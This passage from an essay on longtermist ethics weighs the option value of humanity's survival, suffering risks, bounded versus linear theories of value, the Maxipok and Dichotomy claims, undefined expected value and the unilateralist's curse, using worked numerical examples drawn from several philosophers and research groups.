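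The difference matters when some of the available futures are terrible. Suppose humanity has a 30 per cent chance of a future worth 10, a 30 per cent chance of one worth 2 and a 40 per cent chance of one worth −10. The expected value is −0.4. Now suppose a *lock-in*, an event that makes values, institutions or holdings of power effectively permanent, leaves only the future worth 2. The best available future has fallen from 10 to 2, so by that measure humanity has lost four fifths of its potential, which is arguably an existential catastrophe. But the expected value has risen from −0.4 to 2. A reader of *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested that reducing the risk of undesirable lock-ins is good whatever the rest of the future looks like. The post's writer replied that a lock-in that isn't good might still prevent something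 even worse.

A new technology can give humanity more possible futures while also making it more likely that humanity loses all of them. Ord told the Los Angeles Review of Books that increasingly powerful technologies create unique risks to humanity's entire future, though their benefits have so far been much larger than their everyday risks.

### The argument for waiting

Bostrom argued that if we are profoundly uncertain about our ultimate aims, preserving our ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it has great option value. He thought the best way to make a valuable future more likely was probably to ensure that our descendants are powerful and inclined to use their power well. *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long-Term Future* (Rozendal, 2019) discusses this argument together with a similar one that the philosopher William MacAskill made in 2014. MacAskill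 pointed out that survivors can always let humanity die out later or, more realistically, greatly reduce its population, but nobody can bring humanity back once it is extinct.

The argument is meant to persuade even someone who suspects that extinction would be a good thing. Suppose a woman is 75 per cent sure that it is bad for more people to live. If humanity survives, it will last another 10,000 centuries, each worth −1 if she is right and 1 if she is wrong. Extinction now is worth 0, and carrying on regardless is worth −5,000. But if three centuries of moral inquiry would settle the question, and people would then act on the answer, waiting is worth

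0.25 × 10,000 − 0.75 × 3 = 2,497.75.

Even if she were 99.9 per cent sure, waiting would still be worth about 7. The developer with the irreversible project lost 10 per cent of her payoff by waiting a year, but waiting three centuries would take up only 0.03 per cent of this future.

The inquiry doesn't need to be likely to succeed, either. Suppose it had only a 1 per cent chance of producing an answer, and people would let humanity end if it failed. Waiting would then be worth about 23. But the argument does require that people will let humanity end if they find that they should.

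### Who would have to change course

Rozendal, in the excerpt *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, treats civilisation as an asset and asks whether it meets the usual conditions for high option value. Two of them, uncertainty and irreversibility, more or less hold. Another civilisation might arise after ours, since Earth should stay hospitable to complex life for at least a few hundred million years, but nobody could choose to bring one about if extinction turned out to be a mistake.

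It is much less certain that anyone will be able to make a better-informed choice later. Rozendal classifies future versions of humanity by whether they could significantly change course, and whether they would want to if their prospects looked bad. Changing course takes coordination as well as physical means. Only a humanity with both the ability and the motivation has any option value, but it probably has good prospects anyway. Bad futures mostly come from people who are powerful but unwise or uncoordinated.

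Here are Rozendal's four combinations, with invented numbers for 100 equally likely futures.

| | Could change course | Couldn't change course |
|---|---|---|
| **Would want to** | 40 futures, 4 of them bad | 20 futures, 10 of them bad |
| **Wouldn't want to** | 20 futures, 14 of them bad | 20 futures, 12 of them bad |

Humanity could correct its course in 40 of the 100 futures, but in only 4 of the 40 bad ones, or 10 per cent. People can easily confuse these proportions and assume that if humanity has a 40 per cent chance of becoming wise and well coordinated, it has the same chance of escaping from a bad future.

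Let a good future be worth 10, a bad one −10 and extinction 0. Without the option of stopping, survival is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If people could end every bad future before it did any harm, survival would be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If they can end only a tenth of the bad futures, it is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.9 × 0.4 × 10 = 2.4.

The option therefore adds 0.4 instead of 4. Someone who had confused the two proportions would have put it at 1.6.

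In this example, survival is better than extinction even without the option. The case for survival depends much more on the option for pessimists, who think a good future is less likely.

| Chance of a good future | Value of survival without the option | Share of bad futures people must be able to end for survival to match extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 0% |
| 45% | −1 | 18% |
| 40% | −2 | 33% |
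| 20% | −6 | 75% |
| 10% | −8 | 89% |

So the argument is weakest for the pessimists it was supposed to persuade, unless their pessimism comes mainly from moral uncertainty. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) point out in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that option value is larger in that case. Someone may be pessimistic about the future because she suspects that, on reflection, she would give suffering much more weight than happiness. Wise descendants could discover this and act on it. But if she is pessimistic because she expects her descendants to be selfish, leaving the decision to them gains her nothing.

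The ability to end humanity could also do harm because, as Rozendal mentions, people might use it when the future was going well. If people who can end a tenth of the bad futures also have a probability *m* of ending a good one, the option adds 0.4 but subtracts 6*m*. It does more harm than good if *m* is above one in fifteen.

### Deciding whether to settle space

Brauner and Grosse-Holz think most of the value or disvalue of the long-term future lies in futures where people or their successors settle space, because those futures contain by far the most beings. On this view, our descendants could avoid most of the harm by deciding to stay on Earth, which is less drastic than choosing extinction.

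Even so, they would have to do better than us in several ways. They might need better values or a clearer idea of what settling space would be like, and they would have to put morality above strong economic incentives. They would also need to coordinate well enough to stop any group from leaving. A little progress may achieve nothing, because people who fall just short will settle space anyway.

Our descendants don't need to share our values exactly. Suppose we care about only one thing, and they care equally about that and two others. They may still produce more of it than we would, because they know so much more.

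Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate the problem with made-up numbers for the value of settling space. In their example, we are equally likely, after ideal reflection, to care mainly about preventing bad things or to hold a balanced view that also values creating good ones. Separately, the people in charge are equally likely to be indifferent to what we care about or to share our considered values.

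| | Indifferent people in charge | Good people in charge |
|---|---|---|
| **Preventing bad things matters most** | −100 | −10 (0 if they can decide not to settle) |
| **Balanced view** | −5 | 100 |

The option raises the average from −3.75 to −1.25, a gain of 2.5. If indifferent people also held back whenever settling space was bad, the average would be 25, a gain of 28.75. The option provides less than a tenth of that gain because it removes the loss of 10 but leaves the loss of 100. In a fuller model, where the value of the future has a 90 per cent chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9, the option's estimated value is 0.07.

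The value of the options that survival preserves also depends on who holds them. *The expected value of the long term future* observes that "not everyone enjoys option value", and that those who suffer are relatively less likely to have it. Farmed animals, for example, have no say in whether farming continues. Another reader of the forum post remarks that the argument works best when the person making it will also make the later choice. It isn't very reassuring if machines that want to fill the universe with paperclips first stop to consider whether to make them green or blue.

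### Futures with astronomical suffering

So far every bad future has been worth −10, but some could be far worse. An *s-risk* is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. Lukas Gloor's *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* (2021) compares a future in which life on Earth carries on as it is now with one in which settlers fill space with suffering. If each has a 10 per cent chance, and the second contains a million times as much suffering, then cutting the second's probability to 9 per cent prevents 100,000 times as much expected suffering as turning the first future into a paradise.

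Such suffering can happen without anyone wanting it. Gloor lists competition, conflict, hatred, sadism and indifference among the past causes of large-scale suffering, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz think most of the suffering humans cause today comes from indifference or laziness. This makes the suffering harder to correct. The owners of a factory farm, for example, have the power to close it but may never have thought of it as a mistake.

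An s-risk can also affect a mostly happy future. If 99 per cent of an enormous population are very well off and 1 per cent suffer greatly, the suffering is still astronomical. Such a future may seem well worth creating to people with what Gloor calls *upside-focused* views, which place great weight on creating very good futures, but a disaster to people with *downside-focused* views, who in practice give priority to preventing bad outcomes. The inhabitants could debate ethics at length and conclude that everything was fine. Almost everyone could agree to cure the suffering if that left the happiness intact, but they would disagree about giving up the happiness to avoid the suffering.

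In the worst cases, it may be too late to change course by the time anyone wants to. The forum post quotes Anthony DiGiovanni's guide to reducing s-risks, which describes two ways this could happen. If people settle space before they have reflected together, the distances between their civilisations could make coordination very hard. If artificial agents permanently take power from humans, they may cause astronomical suffering that humans won't be able to stop.

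Gloor therefore thinks the option value of survival helps people with downside-focused views in the cases where they need it least. Someone who works only on preventing extinction and leaves s-risks to later generations is relying on those generations to be careful altruists. If they are, they will already have avoided most of the bad futures. Gloor expects most future suffering to come from events that unexpectedly pass a point of no return, and we may be better placed to prevent those now than our descendants will be.

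### What the objection leaves standing

Gloor still thinks option value makes preventing extinction quite a bit more important. Some risk of suffering would remain even after long and careful reflection, and wise descendants could reduce it. They will also know more about the world and might find reasons to revise their priorities. Finally, if many people come to hold upside-focused views after reflection, the future may contain more of what those views value than it now appears to.

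Survival could be important even to people who care only about suffering, because humanity might discover that the universe already contains a great deal of it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz guess there is a 20 per cent chance of finding that the universe is already full of beings or things we should care about. If so, altruists might spend a quarter of their resources on reducing the harm they find. If future agents also spend 40 times as much on altruism as on deliberate cruelty, they would prevent about twice as much suffering as they created.

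Brauner and Grosse-Holz call these figures wild guesses and the result an upper limit, since there may not be that much suffering to relieve. The comparison counts only suffering created on purpose. Elsewhere they identify indifferent agents as a likely source of most future harm, so including suffering from indifference could easily reverse the result.

Their more persuasive argument for pessimists is that if humans went extinct, another species from Earth or elsewhere might settle space instead. Its values would probably overlap less with ours. Suppose this has a 10 per cent chance of happening after extinction and would be worth −5 on average. Extinction is then worth −0.5, so survival is better by 2.9 instead of 2.4. An optimist might expect the other species to do some good, which would shrink the gap. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this argument should shift pessimists more than optimists.

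Supporters of survival can also try to make good choices more likely. Many of them hope for a *long reflection*, a period in which humanity puts off irreversible steps while it works out what to value. If a long reflection raised the share of bad futures that people could end from a tenth to a half, the option would add 2 instead of 0.4.

A long reflection would be hard to arrange. If 1,000 groups could start settling space, and each independently had a 99.9 per cent chance of holding back, there would be only a 37 per cent chance that they all did. Something would have to restrain the rest, and whoever controlled it would have great power over the outcome. Gloor doesn't think a long reflection without serious drawbacks is the most likely outcome. A long reflection also wouldn't help much if it failed to correct the values people started with. The reader who worried about the paperclips also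 worries about humans who might accept enormous suffering in exchange for enormous happiness, or who believe in harsh retribution.

None of these objections is an argument for extinction. In the example with a 60 per cent chance of a good future, the objection removes most of the value the option adds, but survival is worth 2 even without the option. The forum post rejects increasing the risk of extinction and recommends putting some effort into making the future better if humanity survives. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the option value is small but still judge that efforts to prevent extinction are good on most of the moral views they consider, partly because such efforts often also promote peace and cooperation. *The expected value of the long term future* argues that if our descendants will be altruistic, we have more general reasons than option value to want civilisation to continue.

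The objection does affect how people should divide their efforts. Raising the chance of a good future from 60 to 65 per cent would increase the value of survival by 0.95, more than twice what the option adds. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* likewise argues that existential risk should not be the only priority, because people can influence the long-term future in other ways.

### Consequences nobody has thought of

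These calculations also assume that we can list the ways the future might go. We can't do this if some possibilities have never occurred to us, a condition called *unawareness*. We may know that we are missing something, but we can't estimate the probability or value of a future we haven't conceived of. *Why existing approaches to cause prioritization are not robust to unawareness* (2025) argues that this is a problem for existing ways of deciding which of the world's problems to work on.

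Keeping options open seems a natural response to not knowing what will go wrong, because it could let people fix problems they can't yet identify. This works only if people will be able to correct futures that nobody foresaw, as well as those they planned for.

Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of a future nobody has thought of, worth anything from −10 to 10, and the other 70 per cent is divided between good and bad futures as before. If people could end every bad future, including the unforeseen ones, survival would be worth at least 0.7 × 6 = 4.2. They would know that survival was better than extinction, which is worth 0, even if they knew almost nothing about what was coming. If they could end only a tenth of the bad futures of each kind, survival could be worth anything from about −1 to 4.7. Because that range includes 0, the option to end bad futures would no longer make up for their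 ignorance, and they could not tell whether survival was better than extinction.

They could assume that the unforeseen futures average out to 0, which would make survival worth about 1.7. That may be reasonable, but it is a guess about futures nobody has described. They could also say that survival preserves humanity's ability to solve problems, whatever happens to anyone's welfare. But unless they value that ability for its own sake, they still need a reason to think people will use it well.

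Unawareness is not a reason to favor extinction, since most of the range from −1 to 4.7 is above 0. Some people respond to unawareness by setting long-run effects aside and working where they can see the results, for example by reducing the suffering of animals alive today. That work is worthwhile, but it doesn't settle whether the long-term future will be better with humanity in it.

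## How the value of a future depends on the resources within reach

Whether humanity's survival is good depends partly on how large its future could be. A civilisation that stays on Earth and one that spreads across thousands of galaxies might both be happy and just, but the second has far more matter, energy and time to use. Some evaluators would think it vastly better for that reason, and others would see little difference.

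### Astronomical waste

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated what humanity loses by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, which contains our galaxy, has roughly 10¹³ stars. He supposed that advanced technology could get 10⁴² computer operations per second from each star, and that simulating a human mind would take about 10¹⁷ operations per second. The supercluster could then support 10³⁸ minds at once, so a century's delay would forgo about 10³⁸ lives. Even if we count only biological humans, with 10 billion living around an average star, each second of delay would forgo more than 10 trillion lives.

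Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should care much more about safety than speed, even though these figures seem to favour hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, and we can probably change the date of settlement by only years or decades. One per cent of a billion years is 10 million years, so he reckoned that cutting existential risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of more than 10 million years. A reference entry also called *Astronomical waste* notes that later writers often use the phrase for the cost of failed or flawed expansion, whereas Bostrom meant the cost of delay.

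His argument assumes that a person's welfare counts for no less because many other people are happy or because it comes later. Neither assumption has to hold exactly. Someone who gave each additional life only a billionth of the usual weight would still count a century's delay as a loss equivalent to 10²⁹ lives.

The conclusion is different for someone who cares only about people who are alive now or will exist anyway, for whom more resources are good if they benefit those people. Bostrom observed that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically better off than many people of modest means, which suggests that the benefit soon levels off. But he thought it might not if people could use resources to greatly expand their minds and live for what felt like billions of years. Someone with this view would then have to balance safety against speed, since people alive today can benefit only if the technology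 arrives before they die.

### What ten times as much is worth

On a *linear* view, ten times the resources, used equally well, make a future ten times as good. This conflicts with many people's intuitions. Forethought, a research group, describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live free and wonderfully happy lives, with no wars and hardly any suffering. Few of us would swap it for a 0.1 per cent chance of something even better and a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction. This suggests that value has an upper limit, and that the common-sense utopia is already a good part of the way to that limit.

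Let *x* be the total welfare in a future, with suffering counted as negative. A simple bounded view gives the future a value of *x*/(1 + |*x*|), which lies between −1 and 1. A view that is bounded only above can use the same formula for good futures and give bad ones a value of *x*.

| Total welfare | Linear | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
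| 10 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.50 | −1 |
| −10 | −10 | −0.91 | −10 |
| −100 | −100 | −0.99 | −100 |

Going from 1 to 10 adds 9 to a future's value on the linear view and 0.41 on the other two. Going from 10 to 100 adds 90 on the linear view and 0.08 on the others. For a miserable future, going from −1 to −10 subtracts 9 on the linear view and on the view without a floor, but 0.41 on the view with a floor.

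A floor on how bad a future can be is much harder to accept than a ceiling on how good it can be. Forethought imagines a solar system full of beings who live very long lives in excruciating pain, and a technology that would either end everything painlessly or make this hell ten times larger. If a hell ten times larger is ten times as bad, which Forethought finds fairly plausible, the inhabitants should use the technology only if the chance of the larger hell is below 10 per cent. But if value has a floor and this future is already close to it, making the hell larger makes it hardly any worse, so they could accept a much greater chance of it.

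A different difficulty arises if the value of a future has an upper limit but no lower limit. Suppose a civilisation has a 99 per cent chance of using its resources well and a 1 per cent chance of using them equally badly, and these odds stay the same however much it controls.

| Resources | Linear | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 9.8 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
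| 100 | 98 | 0.97 | −0.02 |
| 1,000 | 980 | 0.98 | −9.01 |

On the last view, the expected value rises until the civilisation has about 9 units of resources, then falls, and turns negative at about 98. This happens because growth soon adds almost nothing to the value of a good future but keeps making a bad one worse. If a bad future is less likely, the fall starts at a higher level of resources, but it still happens. Even when the chance of a bad future is one in a million, the expected value turns negative at about a million units.

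Humanity could reach far more than that. Forethought puts the number of accessible star systems at roughly 10²². If a common-sense utopia around one star is nearly as good as a future can be, the worst that humanity could do with all those stars is more than 10²² times as bad as the utopia is good. A chance of about one in 10²² of that worst outcome would make survival bad in expectation. It wouldn't help if a good civilisation left the extra stars alone, because the harm comes from bad civilisations, which would have no reason to do the same.

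*How hard to achieve is eutopia?* presents a dilemma for anyone who believes that value has a ceiling. If they think it also has a floor, they must tolerate huge amounts of additional suffering in a world that is already terrible, and if they don't, they will probably have to favour human extinction. This is a good reason to doubt that value has a low ceiling, though many people will find the dilemma easier to accept than the idea of gambling away a utopia at odds of a thousand to one.

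### Fussy and easygoing views

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) ask how easily humanity could get most of the value available to it. They define a *best feasible future* as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and give it a value of 1 and extinction a value of 0. A *near-best future* is worth more than 0.9 and a *mostly-great* one more than 0.5. They define these values by comparing futures with gambles, so a future is worth 0.5 if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with equal chances of the best feasible future and extinction.

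On an *easygoing* view, a wide range of futures are mostly great. On a *fussy* view, very few are, perhaps fewer than one in a hundred of those that might come about if humanity survived but people tried no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcome.

On linear views, a future achieves most of its possible value only if it uses most of the resources within reach. About 20 billion galaxies are within humanity's reach, so an ideal society that filled the Milky Way and stopped there would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. The resources probably also have to be put to something close to their best use, because a civilisation that used every galaxy for something half as good would achieve only half the possible value.

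A view can put a ceiling on value and still not be easygoing. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, which may contain a great many alien civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly, and over such a small range value rises almost in proportion to the welfare added. Suppose the rest of the universe contains a million units of welfare. By the bounded formula, adding 10 units is worth 9.9999 times as much as adding 1. Such a view also makes the best choice today depend on how happy aliens are, or how happy the ancient Egyptians were, which seems absurd.

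The ceiling could instead apply to the difference humanity makes. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that such a view can rank one gamble above another even when the second is more likely to reach any given level of overall goodness. Whether the view is fussy depends on how it combines good and bad. It can apply a bounded function *f* to the amount of good *g* minus the amount of bad *b*, giving *f*(*g* − *b*), or to each amount separately, giving *f*(*g*) − *f*(*b*).

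| Future | Joint | Separate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units of good, 1 of bad | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| 5 units of good, none of bad | 0.83 | 0.83 |

On separate views, even a tiny proportion of suffering can greatly reduce the value of a future. Suppose one star's worth of happiness provides half the maximum value that happiness can contribute, and one star's worth of suffering is as bad as that happiness is good. A civilisation that fills 10²² stars with happiness and one with suffering then loses half its value.

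Joint views are easygoing, since a large surplus of happiness makes up for a great deal of suffering. But when the two are nearly balanced, a small addition can change a future's value by an oddly large amount. On these views, a future with a million galaxies of happiness and a million of suffering is worth nothing, and adding a utopia around one star makes it mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this counts against joint views, but I see no better bounded view for someone who wants an easygoing one.

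Someone who can't decide between these views might try to average them. Suppose the common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on a linear view and 0.8 on each of two bounded views. The worst feasible future is worth −1 on the linear view, −1 on the bounded view where value has a floor, and −10,000 on the bounded view where it doesn't. A cautious plan has a 90 per cent chance of producing the common-sense utopia, a 5 per cent chance of the best future and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. An ambitious plan has a 70 per cent chance of producing the best future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of the worst future.

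| | Linear | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious plan | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Ambitious plan | 0.60 | 0.60 | −999.30 | −332.70 |

The average strongly favours the cautious plan, but only because the gap between extinction and the best future is set to the same size under all three views. If we instead assume that suffering is equally bad under the linear view and the view without a floor, the linear view's figures must be 10,000 times larger, and the averages become about 167 for the cautious plan and 1,667 for the ambitious one.

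Moorhouse and MacAskill argue against assigning the best future a value of 1 on every view. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe within our reach was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Someone using this method would then have had to give the linear view less than a billionth of its former weight in decisions about effects of a known size. That seems wrong, but Moorhouse and MacAskill don't claim to know which method is right. The choice of method can reverse the ranking of the plans.

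### Value as a product of factors

A future can also fall short because its inhabitants use their resources for the wrong things. They might fill galaxies with blissful machines that have no friendships or knowledge, which would be a disaster if those things matter in themselves. If only conscious experience matters, a civilisation devoted to scholarship and art might be wasting most of its resources. The inhabitants might also mistreat digital minds, or create far too many people or far too few. Moorhouse and MacAskill stress that they might never notice that their future had lost most of its potential, since they could all be content with it.

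One suggestion is that the value of a future may resemble a product of several factors, each between 0 and 1. If there are ten factors and a civilisation scores 0.8 on every one, it achieves 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent of the maximum. If value is proportional to resources, it would need more than nine times the resources of a perfect civilisation to do as much good. A civilisation that scored 1 on nine factors and 0.01 on the tenth would achieve only 1 per cent of the maximum, although its average score would be 0.9.

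*No Easy Eutopia* illustrates the model with factors drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. With *N* factors, the expected value is 2⁻ᴺ, or about 0.03 for five factors. In the five-factor case, a future at the 75th percentile is worth 0.034 and one at the 99.9th is worth 0.48. Wealth follows a similar pattern, since people who are fortunate in every respect can be hundreds of times richer than people who are fortunate in most.

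One objection to the model is that multiplying is natural for some factors, such as the number of people and their average welfare, but much less so for others. A happy, free civilisation in which everybody was alike would surely be worth something, yet a score of 0 for diversity makes the whole product 0. If the model added the ten factors instead, a civilisation scoring 0.8 on each would achieve 80 per cent of the maximum.

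The result also depends on how we list the factors, just as the number of futures open to the field's owner depended on how we described the furrows. Five factors at 0.8 multiply to 33 per cent. If we split each into two factors at 0.8, the result falls to 11 per cent, although nothing about the civilisation has changed.

The factors are probably not independent either. People who think carefully about how to treat digital minds will probably think carefully about population too. If ten factors are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, their product has an expected value of about 0.001. If all ten always had the same score, it would be 1/11, more than ninety times as high.

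A fourth objection is that the model compares futures with a perfect one rather than with the best feasible one. With ten independent uniform factors, a future at the 99.99th percentile is worth only 0.111 of the maximum, and Moorhouse and MacAskill define the best feasible future as the one at that percentile. A civilisation that scores 0.8 on every factor is worth 0.107, which is about 97 per cent of what was feasible. Their main conclusion still holds, because only about one future in 1,200 reaches even half the value of the best feasible one. The independence objection weakens that conclusion more, since linked factors make good futures much more common.

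MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, likewise multiplies the chance that humanity survives by the value of the future if it does. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century, and the future will be worth 10 per cent of the best feasible one if it does. Making survival certain would add 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 to the expected value. Making the future as good as possible, with the same chance of survival, would add 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, or 36 times as much. Raising the future's value from 10 to 12.5 per cent would be as good as removing all risk to survival.

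These figures measure how much there is to gain, not how much anyone could achieve. MacAskill thinks improving the future is probably harder than protecting it, and he isn't confident that improving it deserves higher priority. A reader of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* doubted whether these questions matter in practice yet, because the same work on AI safety and on who will control AI seems useful under most of the possible answers.

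### Maxipok and Dichotomy

Bostrom proposed a simpler rule, which he called *Maxipok*. People who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Forethought argues against Maxipok, using a formula that separates two ways of doing good. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if we do avoid it, with a catastrophe worth 0. The subscript *x* marks the action under consideration, and *b* a baseline in which one simply wastes the time or money. The action's total impact is

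(*P*ₓ − *P*_b)*K*_b + *P*ₓ(*K*ₓ − *K*_b).

The first term is the action's *existential impact*, and the second is its *trajectory impact*. Maxipok tells us to look only at the first.

Suppose terrorists could use advanced biological weapons to kill everyone, and the risk of extinction this century is 1 per cent. A strong world government would remove the risk, but its authoritarian control and the loss of cultural and moral diversity would permanently reduce the value of civilisation by 5 per cent. If the future is worth 1 when civilisation survives without such a government, the existential impact of creating one is (1 − 0.99) × 1 = 0.01 and the trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05. The government would make things worse by 0.04 overall, but it would still be the right choice under Maxipok.

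The government would be worth having if it removed a risk above 5 per cent, or if the 1 per cent risk recurred every century for at least six centuries, since six centuries would bring the total risk to about 5.9 per cent. So the example shows that following Maxipok can lead to a bad choice, but not that an actual world government would be a mistake.

A defender of Maxipok can say that such cases hardly ever arise, a claim Forethought calls *Dichotomy*. It holds that nearly all possible futures are either close to worthless or close to some very high value, and that nothing we do can produce one in between. If that is true, the only important thing anyone can do is move probability from the worthless group to the valuable one.

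Forethought considers three defences of this claim. One is that any reasonably good civilisation will eventually become nearly ideal, so a future that gets 1 per cent of possible value will go on to get 90 per cent. This depends on whether people will converge on the good, and Forethought objects that an immortal dictator might never want to do so.

Another defence is that if value has a ceiling and most surviving civilisations come close to it, they differ little in value. Suppose the world government reduced welfare, rather than value, by 5 per cent. Under the bounded formula, cutting welfare from 100 to 95 lowers value by only 0.05 per cent, so removing the 1 per cent risk would easily be worth it. But this defence works only if the ceiling is low enough for most futures to get near it and high enough that we aren't near it already. Without a floor on value, bad futures can also still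 differ enormously from one another, so futures no longer fall into two neat groups.

The remaining defence is that the best uses of resources are far better than the rest, which Forethought calls the *Extremity of the Best*. If the best use produces more than a thousand times as much value per unit of resources as other likely uses on average, a civilisation that doesn't choose it will be nearly worthless by comparison. Forethought rejects one quick argument for this claim, that almost every *possible* arrangement of matter has no value. An arrangement can be rare among all the possible ones and still be likely to be built, as General Motors' cars are.

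The evidence about experience is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, more than half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight grow roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and some evidence suggests that pleasant feelings do too.

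Forethought also asks readers to choose between ten years as good as the best moments of their lives and three days of the best possible experience followed by almost ten years of nothing good or bad. Three days are about a 1,200th of ten years, so anyone who prefers the ten good years doesn't think the best possible experience is 1,200 times better than the best they have known. But people may be unable to imagine an experience that good. There was no evolutionary pressure for us to feel the greatest possible joy, because nothing good that happens to an animal in a few minutes can add as much to its reproductive success as being killed takes away.

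Forethought is agnostic about the Extremity of the Best, and that seems right. Moorhouse and MacAskill were more willing to believe that a few uses of resources are far better than the rest, but their argument that linear views are fussy requires only that few uses are even half as good as the best. The Extremity of the Best requires a thousandfold gap.

Even if the best use of resources were a thousand times better than any other, that wouldn't establish Dichotomy, because different groups might control different resources. If people who choose the best use control 30 per cent of the galaxies and everyone else's use is a thousandth as good, the future achieves 30.07 per cent of the maximum. If the resources were divided differently, it could achieve almost any percentage. This is Forethought's most persuasive argument, since it doesn't depend on a theory of which uses are best, and small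 changes in the shares would change the value of the future without causing or preventing a catastrophe.

Uncertainty about Dichotomy also tends to undermine it, because a mixture of two-humped and smoother distributions usually isn't two-humped. The exception is if much more is at stake when Dichotomy is true. But if a view on which the best use is 1,000 times better than the rest deserves extra weight for that reason, a view on which it is 100,000 times better deserves even more. If each such view is a tenth as likely as the one before and has 100 times as much at stake, it adds ten times as much to the expected value, and the total grows without limit.

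### When the expected value is undefined

In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson (2026) argues that this may happen even to someone who is sure of a linear view. Imagine that humanity spreads to places so far apart that the expansion of the universe eventually cuts them off from one another. In each period, every isolated settlement is as likely to found another as to die out. If we begin with one settlement, the expected number is 1 in every period. The total eventually stops growing, but its expected size, summed over all periods, is infinite.

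If life in these settlements might be good or bad on average, the expected good and the expected bad are both infinite. Subtracting one from the other gives no definite answer, so the expected value of the future is undefined, even though every possible future has a finite value.

A small probability that this model is correct is enough to cause the problem. A billionth of an infinite amount is still infinite, so even a tiny chance of such a future makes the expected value of every available action undefined. *K*_b in Forethought's formula is then undefined, and so are both of the formula's terms. We can't say whether the world government is better or worse than doing without it. Nor can we say that saving a child's life is better than doing nothing, or even that two breakfast cereals with identical effects on the future are equally good.

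Physics might resolve this problem, because if the accessible universe can support only so much life, the total has an upper limit and the expected value exists. Forethought notes that the most widely accepted theories seem to allow only finitely many arrangements of matter and energy in the accessible universe. Wilkinson replies that we don't know that growth must stop, since some physicists take seriously the possibility of creating new universes. So they disagree partly about whether we may assign a speculative possibility zero probability. Wilkinson grants that we might know some exotic gambles will never happen, but he thinks ruling out humanity's indefinite survival would be far more overconfident.

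If value has both a ceiling and a floor, expected value always exists. If it has a ceiling but no floor, the possible good is finite and the possible bad is infinite, so every action has an expected value of minus infinity and none is better than another.

Another solution is to let large amounts of value, positive or negative, count for less in decisions about risk. Wilkinson gives the square root as an example, but the distribution he describes makes very large futures slightly too likely for that to work. A cube root would be enough, and would make a tenfold gain count as about a 2.15-fold gain. But we would be choosing an attitude to risk because it makes the calculation work, without any independent reason to think it is correct.

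Wilkinson prefers to keep the linear view and extend the theory of expected value. His *Invariant Value Theory* removes an equal share of probability from the best and worst ends of the distribution, calculates the expected value of the rest, and takes the limit as the share shrinks to zero. To compare two actions, it pairs their outcomes in order from best to worst and applies the same procedure to the differences. If every good future is exactly as likely as an equally bad one, the future is worth 0, and saving a child adds the value of the child's life, as it should.

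One drawback of the theory is that mixing two actions with the same third possibility can change which of them it ranks higher, which violates the independence condition that Wakker defended. Another is that, if enormous good futures are more likely than equally enormous bad ones, the theory implies that any increase in the chance of survival, however small, is better than any benefit to a finite number of people alive today. Wilkinson suspects that every faithful extension of expected value theory will have this implication.

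It also changes the calculation for the world government. In Wilkinson's model, the chance that a future's value exceeds some enormous amount falls with the square root of that amount, so reducing every future's value by 5 per cent lowers that chance by only about 2.5 per cent. If the largest futures are more likely to be good than bad, the theory still ranks having the government below having none when the extinction risk is 1 per cent, but the government ranks higher once the risk exceeds about 2.5 per cent. Ordinary expected value would favour the government only once the risk exceeded about 5 per cent.

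## How the distribution of power affects the outcome

A world government could change the future without inventing anything, just by taking over decisions that separate states now make. Humanity could still bring about the same range of futures, but different people would choose among them, under different rules.

### When anyone can act alone

Imagine that ten landowners each own a site for the high dam that would flood the village. All ten care only about the people in the valley, so none would flood the village on purpose. But each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that the dam would spare it. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, so the chance that somebody floods the village is about 65 per cent. If only one of them could build, the chance of a flood would be 10 per cent.

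Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, gave this problem its name. If each of *N* agents has a probability *p* of wrongly approving a harmful act, somebody carries it out with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

As more people gain the ability to act, the result depends increasingly on whoever is most optimistic, even if nobody is selfish or biased. In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian grazier, imported a dozen or two rabbits, reportedly saying that a few "could do little harm". Many other people could have done the same and hadn't, but his decision was enough to start an infestation.

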